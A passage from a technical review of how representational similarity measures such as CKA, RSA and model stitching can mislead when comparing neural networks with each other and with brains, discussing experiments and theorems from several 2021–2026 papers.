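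On images with the pixel, RSA between the ordinary network and the network with the matching layout was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The networks with the other two layouts scored much lower, although they classified just as well. On images without the pixel, all three scored low. So a network that relied on one pixel appeared similar to a network that relied on the whole object, but only when the test images had the right layout. The researchers made the effect easier to find by computing RSA on only the five images per class that were closest to the class average.

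Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing. The 3,200 images covered eight categories, and a patch of 5 by 5 white pixels indicated the category. When the patches were laid out to fit the monkeys' data, a network that relied only on the patch had as high an RSA score with the monkeys' recordings as a network trained on ImageNet and the original images. The main comparison averaged the images into eight categories, which leaves only 28 distances to match, but the researchers report a qualitatively similar result with all 3,200 images.

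The last experiment used no brain data to place the pixels, which addresses the objection that nature doesn't arrange features to fit a monkey's brain. Its 910 images came from six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects, and artificial objects. The researchers placed the pixels for living things closer to each other than to the pixels for objects, and the pixels for faces closer to each other than to the pixels for bodies. Networks trained on these pixels matched human IT recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary images did. The match was significantly lower when the pixels were placed at random.

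Two systems could appear to agree while relying on different features, if those features follow the same hierarchy of categories. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture. A network that relies on texture and a brain that relies on shape could therefore arrange the categories in the same way.

The experiments by Dujmović and colleagues don't quite support their claim that such errors are probable, not just possible. The experiments show that an ordinary category tree is enough to produce a high score, but they concede that nobody has shown which features drive the published matches between networks and brains. To find out, researchers would have to vary one feature while holding the others fixed, for example by giving a dog's outline the texture of a car. Statistical corrections can't replace this, because a regression can only remove a confounder that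 the researcher has already identified and measured.

### Testing on dogs alone

A 2026 competition showed how much the choice of inputs can change CKA between networks that nobody had manipulated. *The Re-Align Hackathon*, run by the Re-Align Workshop, gave entrants a collection of vision models and two tasks: find the 20 models with the highest average CKA on a hidden set of images, and find 1,000 images on which the models disagreed most. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), a workshop paper by the team that won both tasks, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and that agreement about categories dominates whenever a test set covers many categories.

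For the second task, the team used only images of dogs and their wild relatives. Their competition report, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, writes the representations as X = M + W, where M replaces each input's representation with the mean of its class and W is the deviation from that mean. When all inputs belong to one class, centring removes M, so CKA depends only on W. On the team's 1,000 images, average CKA across about 141 models was 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the same models on the 72nd-place entry.

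It is unclear how much of this drop comes from using only dogs, because the team didn't pick the dog photographs at random. They started with 6,250 photographs and ran a long search for the 1,000 that lowered CKA most among 25 of the models. A fair test would have compared random dog images with random images of everything, then run the same search on both groups and compared those results too.

*Dogs aren't Cars* also overstates its case in claiming that the restriction removes the categorical signal entirely. The photographs came from 118 breeds and seven wild species, each of which is a class in ImageNet, and many of the models had learned to tell these classes apart. Some of the 0.45 similarity that remained, even on images chosen to provoke disagreement, may therefore be agreement about breeds. Some may also be real agreement about pose, background or lighting.

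Another entry, *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, shows the effect of coarse categories more directly. A set of 20 models averaged a CKA of 0.96 on ten easily separated classes, 0.75 on a collection with 100 classes and 0.68 on the hidden images. This decline is consistent with the table of equally spaced classes. But the team had picked these models because they scored high on the ten classes, so some drop elsewhere was to be expected, and the first two scores come from only 500 images each.

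Many categories don't guarantee a high score, contrary to the broad claim that categories dominate whenever there are many of them. For *Maximally Disagreeing Images*, a third team looked for models that were as dissimilar as possible and found 20 with an average CKA of 0.087 on 2,048 ImageNet photographs. In the table, the same number of equally distinct classes gives a score of 0.04, even though the networks agree on every class.

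### Did small networks really converge most?

The other winning entry conflicts with the Platonic prediction that more capable networks are more alike. The team had expected vision transformers, which apply the Transformer architecture to patches of an image, to form the most similar group. According to *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, their best set of vision transformers scored 0.49 and 0.39 on two sets of trial images. An unrestricted search found a set of small, mostly convolutional networks that scored 0.68 and 0.65 on the same trials and 0.76 on the hidden images. The competition's baseline was 0.56.

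*Dogs aren’t Cars* explains this as "capacity-forced convergence". On this account, small networks lack the capacity for idiosyncratic representations, so they encode only the signal that any competent classifier must produce. If that is right, a high CKA can reflect a lack of detail in the representations.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The team also entered a set of larger convolutional networks, which scored 0.74, only slightly less than the small ones. The gap between convolutional networks and transformers was much wider, which suggests that architecture matters more than size. The winning set also wasn't made up only of small models, since it included VGG-11, which has about 133 million parameters. A test of the explanation would need to compare small and large versions of the same architecture on the same images, and separate the agreement about classes from the rest.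 The organisers accepted the competition reports after what they called a light review, so the capacity account is best treated as a conjecture.

### Do rankings carry over to other datasets?

Even if similarity scores change with the inputs, they might still rank pairs of networks in the same order. A researcher could then say that networks A and B are more alike than A and C, whichever images were used. Ciernik and colleagues tested this in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025), using 64 vision models and 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, flowers, aircraft and medical scans. For each dataset, they computed CKA between all 2,016 pairs of models. They then correlated each dataset's scores with those from every other dataset.

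The average correlation was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Pairs of models that are relatively similar on one dataset tend to be relatively similar on another, but similarity on one dataset accounts for only a little over half of the variation in similarity on another. Results on the aircraft and medical image datasets correlated least with those on the others. The pattern of average similarity was much the same when the researchers used RSA or a version of CKA that responds to local structure.

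A model's training objective had the largest effect on how consistent its similarities to other models were across datasets. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, had the most consistent similarities. Similarities between models trained on labelled images and models trained on captioned images were the least consistent. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a representation to particular categories, so that it behaves differently on images outside them. They warn that differences in objective overlap with differences in training data, since only the models trained on captioned images had learned from the largest collections.

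A stable ranking could also come from chance scores, if some networks have a high effective dimension on every dataset.

The same paper also tested the idea that good models are similar. On ImageNet, many pairs of models were highly accurate but dissimilar, and the difference in their accuracy was only weakly related to their CKA. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, accurate models were nearly always similar. Narrowing the inputs to one domain therefore doesn't always expose disagreement, which complicates the lesson of *Dogs aren't Cars*. There may be few good ways to represent closely related classes when a task requires telling them apart. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that whether the Platonic hypothesis holds depends on the dataset.

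### What agreement on categories is worth

A defender of convergence can object that category structure is itself a shared abstraction. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different learners will arrive at the same coarse categories, so discarding the difference between dogs and cars removes the evidence for convergence. Dujmović and colleagues discuss a philosophical version of this objection, which holds that a state's content consists of its relations to other states. On that view, two systems with the same table of similarities represent the inputs alike by definition, even if one relies on shapes and the other on pixels.

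Agreement about categories is agreement, but how much it supports convergence depends on where the categories came from. Two classifiers trained on the same labels may agree only on those labels. Captions also carry human categories. Self-supervised models provide a better test because they train without labels or captions, and Ciernik and colleagues found them less similar to each other than models trained on captions are. This would be expected if human categories supplied part of the agreement, but self-supervised models also differ more in their training tasks, which could explain the result.

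Networks that agree on categories may also recognise them in different ways. The pixel networks classified every image correctly and could reproduce the distances between classes, but they failed when the pixel was removed. To share a concept of a dog in any useful sense, two networks should also agree about unfamiliar dogs in unfamiliar settings. Even if only relations matter, they have to hold beyond one set of images.

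Researchers can measure the two kinds of agreement separately by computing one score on the class means M and another on the deviations W. In the example with dogs and cars, CKA is 1 for M and about 0.01 for W. But any two networks that separate two classes at all will get 1 for M, as will any two networks that both place ten classes equally far apart. Researchers can test whether the networks agree on how the categories are related, such as whether wolves are closer to dogs than to cats, by shuffling which class mean in one network is paired with which in the other and checking whether the correct pairing scores higher.

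## High scores for networks that compute different things

Once a researcher has removed the outliers, corrected for chance and chosen test inputs without obvious groups, the score is a fair measure of how similar the geometry of the two representations is. But the researcher usually wants to know whether the networks compute the same thing. Similar geometry is evidence of that only if trained networks with more similar geometry also tend to compute more similar things.

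### Features that matter equally but take up unequal variance

Defenders of CKA argue that the high-variance directions that dominate its score are the ones that matter most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested whether variance reflects importance by training networks in which two features mattered equally.

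In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard output indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to compute both perfectly, including on inputs that were not in its training data. The two features, the value of the single input and the parity of the four, each determined exactly one output, so they were equally important to the network's behavior.

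The researchers measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature by predicting the layer's activations from the feature's value and recording the share of variance explained. *Representation biases*, a later essay by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that this share was over 50 percent for the easy feature and about 5 percent for the hard one. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard one.

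A gap this large is enough to make CKA misleading. Suppose the network that computes both features has 50 percent of its variance in one direction for the easy feature, 5 percent in another for the hard feature, and 1 percent in each of 45 unrelated directions. Suppose also that two specialists each have half of their variance on their one feature and the rest spread over 50 unrelated directions. The first network's CKA is 0.98 with the easy specialist and 0.10 with the hard specialist, although it computes both features equally well.

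Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA. They trained five networks for each combination of tasks and compared all of them. The networks that computed both features looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task didn't even look much like each other. In a second comparison, networks trained on the same set of hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks trained on several easy tasks with the same inputs.

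This also affects comparisons with brains, because neuroscientists often treat the match between two individuals as the highest score a model could achieve, assuming any remaining difference is noise. In the second comparison, a network that couldn't do the hard tasks would have exceeded that limit.

Lampinen and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier end up with more variance. Hard features can also be computed in more than one way. For example, "exactly one of X and Y is true" can be built from "X or Y" and "not both", or from "X but not Y" and "Y but not X". The two pairs discard different information, so no transformation can turn one representation into the other without error. The gap disappeared only when they both trained the hard feature first and counted the variance due to every pattern of its inputs.

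A low RSA score is reasonable for networks that take different intermediate steps, because they do compute differently. The high scores are still misleading. A network that computes two features can do something that a network with only the easy feature cannot, yet the RSA score barely reflects the difference. The experiments used artificial tasks, though they included convolutional networks and transformers as well as this small network. The bias towards easy features was common, but some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task reversed it.

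### One function, many geometries

These experiments show that the geometry of a network's representations doesn't always reflect what the network computes, but they don't show how large the mismatch can be. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out exactly for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Its output is the input multiplied by two weight matrices, which makes it simple enough to solve on paper.

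Let H be the matrix of hidden representations, with one row per input, and let W be the output weights. For any invertible matrix Q,

$$HW=(HQ)(Q^{-1}W),\qquad HH^\top\;\longrightarrow\;HQQ^\top H^\top .$$

The output stays the same, but the Gram matrix changes unless Q is a rotation or reflection.

In the four-photograph example, suppose the input already contains the animal and the brightness as +1 or −1, and networks A and B must both output them in that form. Network A multiplies the animal by 3 in its hidden layer and by 1/3 on the way out. Network B does this to the brightness instead. They compute the same function, but their CKA is 0.22. If we gradually turned A into B by shrinking the animal feature and enlarging the brightness feature, adjusting the output weights to compensate, the output would never change, but the CKA with the original network would fall steadily from 1 to 0.22.

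A hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, such as the colour of the background, as long as the output weights cancel it. Braun and colleagues worked out every set of weights that fits the training data as well as possible and distinguished four types of solution, the first of which includes the other three.

| Type of solution | What it minimises besides the error | Gram matrix of the hidden layer |
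|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost any |
| Least-squares | the size of the overall map from input to output | almost any |
| Minimum representation norm | hidden activations plus output weights | only one, set by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | both sets of weights | only one, set by the training data |

The least-squares condition restricts what the network does on inputs unlike its training data, but it places no further restriction on the hidden layer. To show how much freedom remains, the researchers found a solution whose hidden representations formed the outline of an elephant. Minimising a norm removes this freedom, except for rotations and reflections. In the example, the sum of the squared weights is 11.1 for both A and B. It reaches its minimum of 4 when both features have the same size, so any two networks that minimise it have a CKA of 1.

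Braun and colleagues then randomly moved networks among solutions of one type while keeping each network's function fixed. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably when either network was a least-squares solution, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant. RSA is therefore informative when both networks minimise the same norm. If one minimises the norm of its weights and the other the norm of its activations, their geometries usually differ, and RSA gives an imperfect score even when they compute the same function.

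Linear regression from one network's activations to the other's did no better. Its fit depended mainly on the types of solution and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function.

Whether trained networks resemble the minimum-norm types depends on what pushes them there. Good performance on new data doesn't, because that depends only on the overall function. For the same reason, robustness to noisy inputs selects least-squares solutions but leaves their geometry free. Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error is proportional to

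$$\|H\|_F^2+\|W\|_F^2$$

plus a constant, which is exactly what the minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise. In the example, small random changes to every weight cause about 2.8 times as much extra error in A or B as in the balanced network.

Penalties on large weights also favour small norms, and ordinary training from small initial weights can too. When Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network of 1,024 hidden units in this way to recognise handwritten digits, its Gram matrix reflected the ten classes. They could still rearrange the hidden representations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. Hidden representations in nonlinear networks can therefore also vary without changing the predictions, but training doesn't have to produce that variation.

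### How extra width makes any score possible

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They studied changes to the weights that leave the output the same for every input. Many such changes were already known, and the researchers proved that all of them affect the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features.

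In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, each operation is simple. A new unit with output weights of zero adds a feature that nothing uses. A copied unit leaves the output alone if the copies share the original's output weights. A unit can also have its input weights multiplied by ten and its output weights divided by ten. The Gram matrix, before centring, becomes

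$$K=\sum_{\ell}\gamma_\ell\,f_\ell f_\ell^\top+\sum_{k}\gamma'_k\,u_ku_k^\top ,$$

where each f lists the activations of a feature that the function needs, each u does the same for an extra feature, and rescaling can give the weights γ and γ′ any positive values.

Duplicating units can by itself change a score considerably. If a network represents the animal and the brightness equally strongly, replacing its animal unit with nine copies gives it the same Gram matrix as network A. The CKA between the original network and the one with copies is 0.78, although both contain the same features and compute the same function.

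Adding features to a network can give it a high similarity score with a network that computes a different function. Suppose we copy all of the second network's hidden units into the first, give them output weights of zero and make their activations very large. The first network still computes its own function, but its RSA score with the second approaches 1.

The range of possible RSA scores grows with network width until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function. For images and other high-dimensional inputs, the range at this limit often includes every score between −1 and 1, whatever the reference geometry. But the width that guarantees this full range is very large for a realistic test set. With n inputs, it is n(n − 1)/2 − 1 units more than the function requires, which is 189 extra units for 20 inputs and 499,499 for 1,000.

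The constructions also require large activations that contribute nothing to the output, which a penalty on the weights would discourage. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, minimising the weight norm removes the unused features and scales the rest by how much they contribute to the function. As in the linear case, the geometry is then unique. The theorems therefore show that a high score can't establish that two networks compute the same function unless something is known about which of the possible solutions training tends to produce, but they don't show that high scores between trained networks are usually false.

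### Identical representations, different learning

Even two identical representations don't guarantee that two networks will learn alike. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, considers a shared set of layers that feeds a final output layer. When the network makes a mistake, the change to the output weights depends on the activations a that enter this layer and on the vector of errors e across its outputs. For two training examples, the similarity of the changes is

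$$g^\top g'=(a^\top a')\,(e^\top e').$$

Suppose two tasks use the same photographs, one labeling them as cats or dogs and the other as indoors or outdoors. Both tasks use the same frozen layers, but each has its own two units in the output layer. The representations are identical, so CKA is 1. But each task produces errors only at its own two outputs, so the dot product of the two tasks' error vectors is always zero, and training on one task changes none of the weights that the other uses.

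A metric computed only from the representations must give this pair the same score as a network compared with itself. This applies to RSA, SVCCA and CKA, and debiasing or calibration can't help because the activations don't contain the missing information.

Sweeney also tested the problem on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, trying to predict which of several tasks would best prepare it for a new one. When the tasks used the same prompts and differed only in the words used as labels, a method based on activations picked the best task 20 percent of the time, no better than chance. A method that also used the errors was right 66.7 percent of the time. But across 100 ordinary text domains, activations alone were competitive, so the failure depends on the tasks being compared.

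The theorem covers only the output layer, and Sweeney doesn't claim that CKA is uninformative in general. The result is also not very surprising, since labels affect the errors but not the frozen activations. Still, people often use similarity scores to predict how well training will transfer from one task to another, and that prediction requires an assumption about the labels that can't be checked from the score.

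*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task whose answer the input determines. But the paper defines representational similarity as functional similarity on one very demanding task, reconstructing the whole input. Networks that are similar in this sense retain the information needed for all of these tasks. CKA doesn't test for this, since Ding and colleagues could delete most of a layer's components before CKA detected the loss. Under the paper's definition, functional similarity is easier to achieve than representational similarity, because two networks can agree on a task while discarding different information that the task doesn't need.

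### Evidence that geometry tracks behavior

Proofs that scores can mislead don't show how often they do. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, give the best evidence in favour of CKA and Procrustes distance. They compared 19 vision networks on 20 datasets, including line-like silhouettes, altered textures, faces and flowers. For each network and dataset, they trained a linear classifier on the activations. They then compared the classifiers' behaviour in several ways, such as whether they confused the same classes or failed on the same images.

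For each metric, Bo and colleagues correlated the similarity of every pair of representations with the similarity of the pair's behavior. The metrics that preserve the distances between inputs had the highest average correlations, at 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for CKA and 0.53 for RSA. The average was 0.22 for CCA and 0.30 for linear predictivity, which measures how well a regression predicts one network's activations from the other's. The researchers suggest that regression does worse because it is too flexible. It can predict an untrained network's activations quite well from a trained network's, even though the untrained network is much less useful.

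The choice of networks probably accounts for part of this result. The researchers included untrained versions of four architectures, and if these are among the 19, 66 of the 171 pairs contain at least one untrained network. A metric can get a high correlation just by separating those pairs from the rest. Procrustes distance separated the two kinds of pair by 3.73 standard deviations, compared with about 0.6 for CCA and linear predictivity. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested coarse distinctions and leave subtler ones, such as different starting weights, to future work.

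Subtle distinctions matter more for convergence claims, because it is already widely accepted that trained networks resemble each other more than they resemble random ones. Ding and colleagues compared models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed and found that CKA in the last layer barely tracked how the models generalized. Both results can hold if geometry reflects large differences in behavior much more reliably than small ones.

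### No metric wins every test

*ReSi* examines smaller differences and many more metrics, applying 24 of them to classifiers for text, images and graphs (data made of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of its six tests check whether a metric's scores track differences in accuracy or output probabilities among ten networks that differ only in random seed. Three check whether a metric can separate groups of networks that differ in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial clue indicated the correct label, or how much the researchers had altered the training inputs. The last checks whether a metric rates layers as less similar the further apart they are in a network.

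The table gives results for one language model, BERT, on the sentiment of film reviews, then for one image network, ResNet-18, on 100 classes of photographs. The first two rows and the last row are rank correlations, and the others measure how well the metric separates the groups. A perfect metric would score 1 in every row. Neighbour overlap here is similar to mutual kNN, but it divides the number of shared neighbours by the total number of distinct neighbours across the two networks.

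| What the metric should detect | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.23 / 0.06 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.33 / −0.02 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Differences in output probabilities | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.40 / 0.24 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random training labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
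| Reliance on an artificial clue | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Altered training inputs | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

No metric is best for language, images and graphs alike. Over all the tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap does best for images, and Procrustes distance is consistently in the better half but doesn't stand out. The difficulty of the tests varies even more than the quality of the metrics. For these two networks, none of the 24 metrics had a correlation above 0.36 with differences in accuracy.

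The row on artificial clues is the most relevant to whether networks compute the same thing, because it compares networks that rely on different features to give their answers. On images, all five metrics in the table separate the groups almost perfectly. The experiments of Dujmović and colleagues, in which a network that relied on one pixel looked like a network that relied on the whole object, don't contradict this result, because *ReSi* uses test images on which the clue is random and no longer follows the classes. With such inputs, the metrics can separate networks by the features they rely on. This success doesn't carry over to language, since even the best of the 24 metrics reaches only 0.64 on BERT.

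The known answers may also be wrong, because researchers can control the training data but not what a network learns from it. A metric may get a low mark because two groups of networks turned out more alike than intended. *ReSi* covers only the last hidden layer in five of its six tests, and it never compares networks built for different kinds of data.

### The argument that hard tasks force agreement

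The results so far suggest that geometry is an unreliable guide to what a network computes. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that this changes when tasks are hard. They build on an informal proposal by Cao and Yamins that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, and so the more alike any two solutions must be. If this is right, the freedom that Braun and colleagues describe matters little for networks that solve hard tasks.

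The first of two main theorems concerns networks whose representations match in two successive layers, up to a linear map and a constant shift. A ReLU unit switches on when its input crosses zero, which puts a kink in the layer's output at that point. A linear map can't remove or create a kink, so the two networks must have kinks in the same places. Every unit that the task uses in one network therefore has a counterpart in the other, up to scale. If the task requires at least m such units in a layer of d units, then at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units match.

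The second result is that if the final layers of two networks match, the layers before them also match, one after another back from the output. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering", and conclude that networks and brains that solve the same hard tasks are likely to converge.

The guarantee doesn't extend to raw RSA and CKA. In the nine-copies example, two networks have exactly the same features but a CKA of only 0.78. Yamins and Nayebi therefore divide the Gram matrix into a core that the task determines and a remainder due to duplicated, rescaled or unused features. Once the remainder is removed, RSA and CKA follow the same pattern as unit matching. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that a near-perfect CKA implies a good Procrustes fit, but the CKA must be very close to 1. In the earlier ten-direction example, the CKA was 0.92 but the normalised Bures similarity was only 0.53.

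The correction also leads to a disagreement with Bo and colleagues. Unlike raw CKA, regression can ignore duplicated features, so Yamins and Nayebi predict that regression will track behavior better among networks that perform well. They attribute Bo and colleagues' opposite finding to the untrained networks in the comparison. This explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested the prediction.

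The first of the theory's three assumptions about the networks is that their outputs match on all the inputs considered, up to a linear map and a shift. This is much stronger than equal accuracy. Another version of the theory allows approximate matches, but errors can then grow from layer to layer. The bound contains the squared error, so if each layer can double the error, ten layers can multiply that term by about a million. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated how large the growth is in real architectures.

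Theiss and colleagues give a small example of why accuracy isn't enough. They trained networks with two hidden ReLU units to compute whether exactly one of X and Y is true, and found six solutions in two families. All six give the right answers, but the Gram matrices of the two families are nearly uncorrelated, because the networks compute different functions between the four points that define the task. This task is far too easy for Yamins and Nayebi's theory to apply, but that leaves open how hard a task has to be.

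The second assumption is that the networks are minimal, meaning that no layer contains redundant units. The third is that training doesn't lead to exceptional weights for which zippering fails. Such weights are vanishingly rare among all possible weights, but trained weights aren't random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason for training to lead to the exceptions, but leave the question for future work.

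Minimality is the assumption most open to doubt, because modern networks have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the relevant comparison is between the number of units a task requires and the width of a layer. A vision transformer has to encode everything it has learned about images in representations of 768 units, and language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that they use the extra capacity. But this evidence is indirect. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring minimality by removing units or retraining narrower networks to see when performance drops.

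Some existing results suggest otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues deleted parts of large image networks with little loss of accuracy, so at least some trained networks contain redundant computation. Theiss and colleagues add that harder tasks don't reduce the number of solutions if networks grow along with the tasks, as they arguably do in practice. Trained networks may still be close enough to minimal for an approximate version of the theory to hold, but nobody has shown that they are. The published scores that support convergence also usually lack the correction that the theory requires.

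The theory also has few implications for networks with different tasks. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish their claim from the Platonic hypothesis, where they expect much weaker agreement. They note that support for that hypothesis is still mostly empirical.

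## Model stitching as a test of shared function

Model stitching joins one network's early layers to another's late layers. It tests function more directly than a similarity score does, and its results are in easily interpreted units, such as percentage points of accuracy lost.

### How to stitch two networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method for image classifiers. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general way to compare networks. The network that supplies the early layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the late layers is the receiver. The procedure has five steps:

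1. Choose a layer in each network. Keep the sender's layers up to that point and the receiver's layers after it.
2. Freeze the weights of both parts.
3. Insert a small trainable map that turns the sender's activations into vectors of the receiver's width.
4. Train only the map, usually on the receiver's own task.
5. Measure the error of the stitched network on test data and subtract the error of the intact receiver.

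The difference is the stitching penalty. If f stands for the sender's early layers, g for the receiver's late layers, s for the map and L for the test error, then

$$\text{penalty}=\min_{s\in\mathcal S} L(g\circ s\circ f)-L(\text{intact receiver}),$$

where 𝒮 is the set of maps the researcher allows. At a penalty of zero, the sender's early layers serve the receiver as well as its own did. A negative penalty means they serve it better. Unlike CKA, the penalty can change when the two networks swap roles.

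Some map is necessary because the numbering of units is arbitrary. When Lenc and Vedaldi joined two image classifiers without a map, the error was over 99 percent. For networks A and B from the four-photograph example, the map only has to divide A's animal unit by 3 and multiply its brightness unit by 3. This gives exactly B's activations, so the penalty is zero for any task, even though the CKA between A and B is 0.22.

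### Why the map has to be simple

An untrained network often preserves much of the information in a photograph, even though it hasn't learned to organise that information. A powerful map could therefore classify the photograph by itself and pass suitable activations to the receiver. The stitched network would be accurate, but only because the map had learned the task.

For convolutional networks, the usual map is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map to the channel values at every position in the layer's grid and can't move information between positions. Between two layers with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, it has 4,096 weights, whereas an unrestricted linear map would have about 4.3 billion. For transformers, the equivalent is the same linear map applied to every token. Bansal and colleagues point out that such a map can be merged into a neighbouring layer, so the stitched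 network has the same architecture as the originals.

The choice of stitching map also determines which differences the test detects. Suppose we shuffle the grid positions in a layer in the same way for every image. CKA with the original layer stays at 1, because the shuffle is an orthogonal transformation and CKA ignores those. But a 1×1 convolution can't undo the shuffle, so a receiver that relies on the spatial layout would perform badly.

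Even a small map learns something, so the test, like CKA, needs a baseline. The natural baseline is a sender with random weights. Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one and found a high penalty at late layers but a low one at early layers. CKA showed the same pattern. Early-layer stitching can therefore succeed even if the sender has learned nothing.

They also removed the limit on capacity by freezing the early layers of an untrained 164-layer network and retraining everything above them. The resulting accuracy could fail to distinguish the untrained layers from trained ones. In another check, they enlarged the stitching convolution from 1×1 to as much as 9×9, which hardly changed the error. But both networks were trained and already stitched well, so a larger map had little left to improve. Repeating the check with a random sender would be a harder test.

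### Which layers are interchangeable

The receiver in Lenc and Vedaldi's experiment was AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained on ImageNet. The three senders had similar architectures. One was trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scenes), and one on a mixture of both. The researchers trained each map on ImageNet images. The intact AlexNet had an error of 43 percent.

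| Layer where the networks join | Error with ImageNet sender (%) | Error with mixed sender (%) | Error with Places sender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| 4 | 46 | 49 | 54 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | 65 |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic image codes and the fifth is more specific to the task. They noted that even the worst result is far better than chance, but an untrained sender would have been a stricter comparison. The perfect result at the first layer is weak evidence of shared learning, because Bansal and colleagues found low early-layer penalties even with untrained senders. The growing gap between the ImageNet and Places columns is more informative, because the same kind of map produced both columns.

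### Different seeds, training data and objectives

Bansal and colleagues tested what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. They first paired networks that differed only in their random seed, using residual networks of several widths and depths, a small convolutional network and a vision transformer. Wherever they joined two networks, the error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. The result was similar when the networks had learned from separate sets of images. Bansal and colleagues conjecture that almost all networks trained in the same way can be stitched at every layer, a property they call stitching connectivity.

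Next, they varied the training objective by stitching ImageNet networks trained with three self-supervised methods into a network trained on labels. The penalty was at most 5 points. They also used senders trained on poorer labels, either "animal" or "object" in place of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or the ten classes with some or all labels replaced at random. The first half of the sender's layers worked as well as the receiver's own, except when all the labels were random.

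The Anna Karenina scenario also predicts that better networks have better versions of the same representations. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a receiver trained on 10,000 images. Its accuracy improved when they replaced its early layers with those of a network trained on 25,000. Early layers from wider networks improved narrower networks, but not the other way round, and layers trained for longer improved a receiver from the middle of training. These improvements were not guaranteed, since the better network could have learned features that the weaker network's late layers could not use.

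The experiments also showed that some layers need less training data than others. The researchers trained the first three and last three layers of a network on 5,000 images, froze them and trained the rest on all 50,000. The network's accuracy was within 2 or 3 percentage points of that of a network trained normally. These results are some of the best evidence for convergence among image classifiers, although most pairs shared an architecture and all were tested on classification.

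### Fitting the map to the task or to the activations

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, worked on stitching at the same time as Bansal and colleagues and compared two ways of finding the map. Task loss matching trains the map through the frozen receiver to make the stitched network's output correct, or as close as possible to the intact receiver's output. Direct matching ignores the output. It uses least squares to find the map M that best turns the sender's activations X into the receiver's activations Y:

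$$\min_M \|XM-Y\|_F .$$

The researchers stitched networks that differed only in their seed. On a 20-layer residual network, stitching with task loss matching kept nearly all of the receiver's accuracy at most layers, and 80 percent of it in the worst case. Direct matching worked fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several.

They also stitched a sender trained on ImageNet into a receiver that recognises 40 attributes of celebrities' faces, such as whether a person is smiling. At one middle layer, task loss matching kept 98 percent of the receiver's accuracy and direct matching kept 93 percent. Both numbers overstate how well the stitching worked, because always giving the most common answer for each attribute already achieves 88 percent of the receiver's accuracy. Task loss matching kept about 87 percent of the receiver's advantage over that baseline, and direct matching kept only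 about 47 percent.

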